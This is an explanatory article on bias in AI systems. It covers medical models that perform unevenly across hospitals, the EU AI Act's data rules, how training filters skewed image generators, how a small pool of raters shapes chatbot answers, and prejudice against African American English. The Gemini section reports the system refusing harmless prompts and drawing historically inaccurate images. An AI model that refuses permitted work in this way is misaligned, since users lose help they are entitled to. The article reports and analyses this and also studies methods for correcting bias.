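A model can have equal error rates for two groups at one hospital and unequal rates at another, even if it works the same way at both. Suppose it detects every severe case of a disease and 60% of mild cases. At the first hospital, half the cases in each group are mild, so the model misses 20% of cases in both groups. At the second, three quarters of group B's cases are mild, while group A's mix is unchanged. There, the model misses 30% of group B's cases and still 20% of group A's.

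Comparing AUCs at the new hospital might not reveal the problem. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, but doctors act on one. As *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, a good overall AUC doesn't show whether the model misses more disease in some groups than in others at the chosen threshold. A hospital therefore has to check error rates on its own patients at its own threshold.

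Later studies suggest that local checks are still needed even when models are larger or retrained. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined models that learn from X-rays and text without separate diagnostic labels. Across five collections of chest X-rays, the models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and the problem was worst for groups such as Black women.

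*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) studied a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, a task that doesn't involve images. Gaps between groups of patients widened when the researchers tested the model on US veterans, among whom prolonged use was more common. Differences in AUC remained even after they retrained it.

Hospitals that buy a finished product rarely have its training data, so they depend on the results the vendor reports for each group. In June 2026, Walston, Takita and colleagues published a review of this reporting for commercial radiology products. Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement of the review, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), warns that such products may be forming and amplifying bias against demographic groups. A review of reporting can reveal which groups a vendor left out, but not how the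 product performs for them.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. These systems include many used for hiring and credit decisions, and AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's full current text.

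Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, which matters for a model that moves between hospitals. Developers have to consider how they collected and labelled the data and what they assume the data measure. That last duty would have required the developers of the care programme to examine its central assumption, that cost measures illness.

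Developers must also look for biases likely to harm people's health, infringe their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article mentions feedback loops in particular. It doesn't specify a test or a maximum gap between groups, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that this leaves developers unsure how much effort is enough. A G-AUDIT report could be part of the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the system.

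Many checks for bias require data on which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to data on age or sex. The original Article 10 of the EU's AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to others and postponed Article 10.

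| | Original Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Developers of high-risk systems | Also organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI |
| Article 10 applies to systems for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 applies to medical devices and some other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

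The organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must limit reuse, control access, protect people's identities and record why it needed the data. It may not let other parties see the data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

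These rules protect patients but may make some checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep an independent auditor from seeing the group labels. A developer who deletes the labels after correcting a model would also have to collect them again to test whether the correction still works at another hospital.

In its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), published in June before the final text, the European Disability Forum objected to the wider permission. It argued that the proposal made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users, and that this was especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The final law partly supports this objection, because it states that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias. But a developer without group labels can't measure many of the gaps the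 forum wants corrected.

The permission already applies, although Article 10's duties do not yet. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and its preamble states that developers should be able to start checking for bias before those duties begin.

Medical devices remain within the Act's full scope. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to exempt them from most of its rules. Their coverage could still change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit requirements such as Article 10 because product law already provides at least equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) adds that a separate proposal would make medical device law the main framework for these products.

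Article 10 may also not apply to many existing products for years. The new rules won't cover a medical device put on the market before 2 August 2028 unless its maker later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company could therefore start selling an X-ray model to private clinics in July 2028 and keep selling the same design without ever meeting Article 10's requirements for its training data.

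## Image generators: safety filters that skewed the data

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and draw new ones to match a written prompt. Developers usually delete unwanted pictures before training, which can itself introduce bias. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how this happened in the training data for the company's generator DALL·E 2.

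### How the filters changed the data

To remove sexual and violent images from its training data, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise them, starting from a few hundred examples of each kind and adding human labels for difficult cases. It set the thresholds to catch nearly every harmful image, even if that meant deleting many harmless ones, because it reasoned that it could teach a model new things later but could not easily make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the deleted images broke no rule.

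To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator called GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost only images of men. OpenAI also found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the web might contain more sexualised pictures of women, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

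These overall figures are too small to explain the CEO images. If women had made up 30% of the CEOs and the filters had removed pictures at those two rates, women would still have made up 28% of those left. Either the filters removed female executives at a much higher rate than other women, or the model amplified a small change in its data. OpenAI published no separate count for CEOs.

### Weights from a classifier

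OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting the filtered data. The usual formula requires the probability of each image in both the target and the training data, which is very hard to calculate for photographs. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, used a way around this. The developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of images from two collections to predict which one an image came from. Its output supplies the weight:

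$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}.$$

The second step follows from Bayes' rule, because the classifier sees equal numbers from each collection. If it gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Nobody has to label the images by gender or any other trait. In tests on celebrity photographs, Choi and colleagues reduced the measured bias by about a third compared with simpler methods.

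The correction works only if the classifier is imperfect. A classifier that had learned the filter exactly would recognise every deleted image but could not tell which collection a surviving image came from, so all the surviving images would get the same weight and the skew would remain. OpenAI therefore chose a simple classifier that could learn only broad categories. It can detect that pictures of women are scarcer in the filtered data and give more weight to those that remain.

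After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the original captions and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words here, but its earlier figures show the correct order.) OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model, continuing its training with the new weights. It says the results for its problem prompts came much closer to those of the unfiltered model, but it gave no figures for the images themselves.

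### What weights cannot bring back

Suppose a filter removes 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men from a collection with 1,000 of each. Women then make up 800 of the remaining 1,750 pictures, or 45.7%. Weighting each picture of a woman by 1.25 and each picture of a man by 1.05 restores the equal split. OpenAI's formula would give weights of 1.09 and 0.92, which are in the same proportion and so also restore the equal split.

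But the filter does not remove pictures at random. Suppose 200 of the women are swimming, and the filter wrongly flags most of these pictures as sexual content.

| Pictures | Original | After filtering | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women swimming | 200 | 20 | 25 |
| Other women | 800 | 780 | 975 |
| Men | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |

Women are again half of the total, but swimmers have fallen from 20% of the women to 2.5%. A classifier that recognised swimming could give the 20 remaining pictures of women swimming a weight of 10, but the model would still have only those 20 examples to learn from. No reweighting could help if the filter had removed all 200.

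A developer can avoid some of this loss by changing the filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company relaxed its broad filters for the next generator and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation. This left more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, though the card doesn't say by how much.

Quality filters can cause similar problems. Many developers use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to discard images whose captions seem not to fit. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a CLIP filter that keeps the top 30% of a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The filter was more likely to remove material about LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the collection, so the filter made their under-representation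 worse. A separate filter meant to remove sexual content had let explicit images through.

### Which mixture to aim for

OpenAI's correction aimed to match the unfiltered web data, so it preserved whatever bias those data already contained. The company said that fixing the original bias was beyond the scope of its post.

Bias in web images can be considerable. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in a public collection of about 400 million web images. The software classed 42% of them as men, 35% as women, and many of the rest as unclear. People classed as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the whole collection.

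Girrbach and colleagues also compared the data with pictures by Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on a related collection. For a large set of social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in the data and in the generated pictures. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between roles, so the data predict fairly well which roles the model will draw as female. But the result doesn't show that the model reproduces the proportions in its data, because a generator whose share of women was 20 percentage points too low in every role would also fit a straight line perfectly.

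A developer could instead aim to match the real population or to produce an equal split. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the people shown with the US workforce. The table gives results for SD 3 Medium, the newest version they tested.

| Occupation | Women in pictures | Women in US workforce | Distance from workforce | Distance from equal split |
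|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 58% | 87% | 29 points | 8 points |
| Social worker | 55% | 82% | 27 points | 5 points |
| Teacher | 55% | 74% | 19 points | 5 points |
| Programmer | 0% | 22% | 22 points | 50 points |
| Construction worker | 0% | 4% | 4 points | 50 points |

The pictures of nurses are close to an equal split between women and men, which is far from the actual workforce. Those of construction workers are close to the workforce but far from an equal split. Whether the generators seem to have improved also depends on which of these two targets is used. Across all 20 occupations, the share of women was on average 27 percentage points below the workforce in the oldest version and 20 points below in SD 3 Medium, but the average distance from an equal split was 29 points in both. The two versions in between did worse on both measures. Software classified the gender of the people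 in the pictures, and a researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48.

Matching generated images to the workforce requires choosing a country and a definition of each job. In the US, women make up 48% of scientists overall, but Gupta and Brown put the figure at about 20% in physics and 75% in psychology. Matching also reproduces any unfairness in who gets which job. An equal split between men and women avoids that but doesn't reflect the actual workforce.

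OpenAI has acknowledged that its choices may not match the population of any country or culture. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) said that its data did not imply a single correct balance, and that the company hoped to eventually adapt pictures to each user's location. Asking users may not settle the matter either, since *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators and found that standard measures of bias agreed only partly with people's ratings.

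### Balancing the training data

Once developers have chosen a target, they can select training data to match it. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested how much this helps by training more than 150 models that match images with text. In simplified form, their method looks for weights $q$ that satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0.$$

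Here $s$ is 1 if an example shows a woman, $y$ is 1 if it involves a certain occupation, and $\pi$ is the target share of women. The first condition makes women a share $\pi$ of the weighted data, and the second makes them the same share of the examples for that occupation. Because $\pi$ is the same for every occupation, the method can be set to produce an equal split but not a workforce in which 22% of programmers and 87% of nurses are women.

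Balancing the training data worked better against a model's general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" than against its stereotypes about jobs. The general tendency depended mostly on the most recent training data, so balancing only the final tenth of training was enough to reduce it. The association between gender and occupation faded gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data. If image generators behave the same way, a short period of fine-tuning like OpenAI's would restore the number of women more easily than it would break the link between CEOs and men.

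Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the association between gender and objects that could act as proxies for it, such as briefcases. This further reduced the general preference for one gender but made the job stereotypes harder to remove, probably because the method could not meet so many conditions at once.

Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at finding the right caption for a picture. It had removed some examples with people in them, which matter little in most classification tests but are common in tests with captions. With a newer type of model and cleaner data, balancing slightly improved both abilities. In that experiment, the model had to choose whether a man's or a woman's photograph showed someone with a given job. The largest gap for any job fell from 39 to 30 points on one set of photographs and from 38 to 34 on another. The researchers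 conclude that balancing helps but is not enough on its own.

### Gemini and the missing context

Developers can also change how the finished system responds to prompts without changing the training data. When OpenAI first tested DALL·E 3 with users, most of the people in its pictures were white, young and female. The company had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests to describe more varied people. Early versions of this rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human.

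Google had more serious trouble with its Gemini chatbot, which gained an image feature in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world might want that for a prompt such as "someone walking a dog". But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said Google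 had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, but he did not say whether the system rewrote prompts or used some other method.

No single demographic mix suits every prompt. A request for football players allows a much wider range of people than a request for German soldiers in 1943, and a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" has already specified the person's race. OpenAI now tests whether pictures fit the request, using prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the expected answer doesn't vary. Its 2025 addendum reports that pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

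Asking for diversity in the prompt can also overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with ones designed to reduce stereotypes. With the revised prompts, the share of white CEOs drawn by Google's Imagen 4.0 fell from 100% to zero, and the share of women among its software engineers rose from zero to 90%. A likely reason is that a generator draws each picture separately, so it can't balance one against the others and may respond to the instruction the same way each time. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only ten pictures for each combination of prompt and job.

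### What current generators draw

OpenAI's 2025 addendum also reports results for prompts that describe one person without giving a gender or race. Of the people GPT-4o drew, 79% were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3. The DALL·E 3 figures seem to contradict the company's earlier statement that the model tended to draw women. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since the earlier finding came partly from users' own requests and the later one from a fixed set that included "a doctor".

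Even small changes in a prompt's wording can matter. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four prompts that stated no gender or race, and had each generator draw 400 pictures per prompt.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1% | 87% |
| "an individual" | 8% | 90% |
| "a person" | 36% | 99% |
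| "someone" | 73% | 100% |

Across both generators, 62% of the people in the images were women, but this average hides how strongly each generator favoured one gender. Software classed about 96% of the people from each generator as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian. These labels are too coarse to show that Gemini's people had noticeably darker skin on average than GPT's. Balestri used the developers' programming interfaces, so results may differ in the Gemini and ChatGPT apps.

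OpenAI still uses safety classifiers to filter its training data, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). Neither that card nor the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, gives figures on the gender or race of the people the models draw. Outsiders can measure any imbalance in the generated images, but they can't determine how much of it the filters caused without the original and filtered data.

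## Language models trained on the preferences of a few raters

A language model trained only on web text can continue a passage but often answers questions badly. Chatbot developers therefore show raters pairs of the model's answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets a small group of raters influence the answers that everyone else gets.

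### How comparisons become a chatbot's answers

Training usually has three steps, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues explain in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Developers first fine-tune the language model on examples of good answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

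$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 0.32 means A wins 58% of the time.

In the last step, developers adjust the chatbot $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model after the first step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a slightly higher score makes an answer much more likely.

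Suppose two groups of raters compare answers A and B to the same question. Group 1 prefers A 70% of the time and group 2 prefers it 10% of the time. The chatbot initially gives the two answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Raters from groups 1 and 2 | Comparisons won by A | Chatbot's final use of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% | 96% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% | 2% |

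The rows differ only in which raters the developer hired, but this reverses the learned preference, so the chatbot goes from nearly always giving A to nearly always giving B.

### Unrepresentative raters and outvoted users

If the users are split equally but the raters are split 80 to 20, group 2 is under-represented among the raters. The developer could bring A's share back to 40% by weighting each comparison from group 2 by 2.5 and each from group 1 by 0.625, but only with a record of who made each choice. Anthropic's public collection of "helpful and harmless" comparisons has no such record. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people.

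If the users are also split 80 to 20, the raters represent them perfectly and 58% is the right average. But the chatbot gives A 96% of the time, even though group 2 prefers B 90% of the time. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help, because the harm comes from reducing two opposed preferences to one score. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that a single reward model causes a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback falls.

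### Comparisons as votes

A reward model's input normally includes the prompt and the answers but not who is choosing or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It proves that when hidden context affects people's choices, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

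Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats each of the others head to head, but the reward model gives Y the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits from the Borda count. It isn't obviously a failure here, since Y is everyone's first or second choice and 40% rank X last. It is more troubling that X would win if the data left out Z, which hardly anyone wants.

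Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank Y last, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but responses that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons. If the gain were only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but the comparison results would be the same.

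Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but it does not do so with the grant.

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts that A beats B with probability

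$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 58% win rate could come from a small difference in means with little disagreement, or from a larger difference with a lot. One pair of answers can't separate these cases, so the model also needs to learn from comparisons with other answers.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's collection, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. The method had detected the conflict, but a developer would still have to find out what the disagreement was about and decide what to do.

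### Whose ratings: the PRISM data set

To study how the choice of raters matters, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held about six conversations each with language models, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

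The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral-7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. People also disagreed about answers to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let samples of American participants choose one model for everybody. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Judged only by average satisfaction across the whole population, samples of 100 white people chose better than representative samples of 100, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

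No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample came top in 45% of the conversations where it appeared. Participants usually chose from four answers, so chance alone would give about 25%, and close competition between models may explain part of the shortfall from a majority. Developers have since replaced these 2023 models, but the disagreement between people is less likely to have disappeared.

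### Answers that nobody offered

Even a perfectly chosen panel can rate only the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between AI-generated answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. The answers differed in how traditional or secular they were, and in whether they stressed individual freedom or economic and physical security.

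People's preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 leading models gave mostly secular answers that stressed individual freedom. By the researchers' measure, the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may be somewhat too low, because the main analysis excluded every case where a participant preferred an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

The narrow range of answers limits what a model can learn from raters' comparisons. Someone grieving might want a chatbot to draw on their faith, but raters can't express that preference if both answers are secular. Reweighting the raters would not help either, just as reweighting images could not restore a kind that a filter had removed completely. In sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, a traditional answer appeared only 15% of the time on average, and one stressing security 30%. When the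 researchers asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then trained models to favour each kind of value. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the varied sets, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both made the choices and scored the results, so this experiment shows that the varied sets made the preferences learnable, but it didn't test whether people liked the new models better.

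Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to collect Community Alignment, which they released in 2025.

| | Anthropic's collection | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so developers can see how much people disagree about one question instead of guessing it from ratings of different conversations. But the dataset covers only five countries.

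### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the single reward model with one for each group and train the chatbot for whichever group currently gets the lowest reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The algorithm doesn't require group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats.

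The researchers tested this by having GPT-4 simulate the choices of raters from two groups with different preferences. The table shows how often a reward model predicted each group's choices and how often the finished chatbot beat the original by that group's standards.

| Training | Prediction, group 1 | Prediction, group 2 | Wins, group 1 | Wins, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
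| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Max-min | – | – | 58% | 60% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, because it had learned the majority's opposing preferences. Max-min training seems to fix this, but the researchers appear to have trained that chatbot on equal numbers from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the top row. There, the minority gained eight percentage points, or about four of the 50 test prompts.

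They also tried an 80 to 20 split with GPT-2, an early language model, where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) pursue a similar goal without a separate reward model. They train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using the same objective that group DRO uses for images, $\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$, where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$.

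Researchers fine-tuned a small Google model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference training, their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. Two countries needed extra weight. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so scarce data would then not explain why the model did badly there.

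The prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one. But the training treated each country's most popular answer as the right one, which overrides minority opinions within that country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst case may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance worst-case and average performance.

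### The average user, the worst-served group or each person

Suppose the users in the earlier example are split 80 to 20, and that a user counts as satisfied if the chatbot gives the answer they would have chosen.

| Chatbot's rule | Group 1 satisfied | Group 2 satisfied | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the average user: always A | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Protect the worst-served group: A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
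| Adapt: A for group 1, B for group 2 | 70% | 90% | 74% |

Serving the average user satisfies as many people as a single answer can, but nearly all the people it leaves dissatisfied are in group 2. Chakraborty and colleagues defend the max-min rule with an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, that a society should raise the welfare of its worst-off members. In this example, the rule lowers satisfaction in the larger group by 20 points. It can also give a very small group a great deal of influence. In the grant example, giving more weight to strong preferences would help low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

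Adapting to each person looks best in the table because it avoids the conflict, but the chatbot has to know or guess which group a user belongs to. A wrong guess would leave someone in group 2 with the answer they like least. Adaptation also doesn't protect people outside the conversation. If a user wants help harassing a neighbour, an answer that satisfies the user harms the neighbour, who had no say in it.

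Kirk and colleagues ask whether developers should treat some feedback as illegitimate. They point out that a user's preferences can conflict with other people's interests or with the user's own, as when someone wants a chatbot to act human despite evidence that this can do harm. Such cases are the main argument for setting fixed limits for all users and letting the chatbot adapt within them.

The PRISM survey gives some support for this division. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a chatbot reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and opinions varied widely. A common standard of accuracy would therefore satisfy most people, while tone and values leave more room for adaptation. But someone still has to set the limits on that adaptation, and a small,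 unrepresentative group could do that as badly as it rates answers.

### Prejudice against African American English

A chatbot that adapts to its users may infer who they are from how they write, and dialect is a strong proxy for race. Over 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models for prejudice against this dialect. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave the models texts in African American English and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked what the writer was like.

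The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and their writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

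Feedback training hid the problem without removing it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the adjectives the models used from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

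The improvement in the top row was statistically significant and the change in the bottom row was not. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Raters recognise open racism and mark it down, but common feedback data sets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

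Feedback can even add to the prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models are biased against African American English. In some cases a model reversed its choice between two answers when only the dialect changed, for example from "It goes against my values" to "It go against ma values". Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, put the average loss of accuracy at about 4%. They also cite estimates that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text, partly because quality filters remove it. A reward model built on a language model trained on these collections has had little exposure to the dialect before it is trained on raters' choices.

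### Tests of newer models

The prejudice persists in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in dialect. All three models favoured standard English when they rated the tweets separately, and the gap generally grew when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, it grew by about half. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of single applications would suggest.

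Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2024 study's finding that open prejudice had faded. But they named a dialect, whereas the 2024 study named a group of people, and a model could have learned to describe African Americans favorably while still treating their dialect as bad English.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test that included Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model read 15 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English. It chose "lazy" to describe the writers of 10 of the African American English sentences and 3 of the standard ones. When it had to choose between janitor and software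 engineer, it picked janitor for 14 and 8 respectively. The pairs don't always match, since "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in one and the standard version of another contains "ain't". The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is, and neither this test nor the larger ones covered the most capable models of late 2026.

Corrections have had mixed success. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap between the dialects for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When the model rated both versions side by side, the gap widened for most traits.

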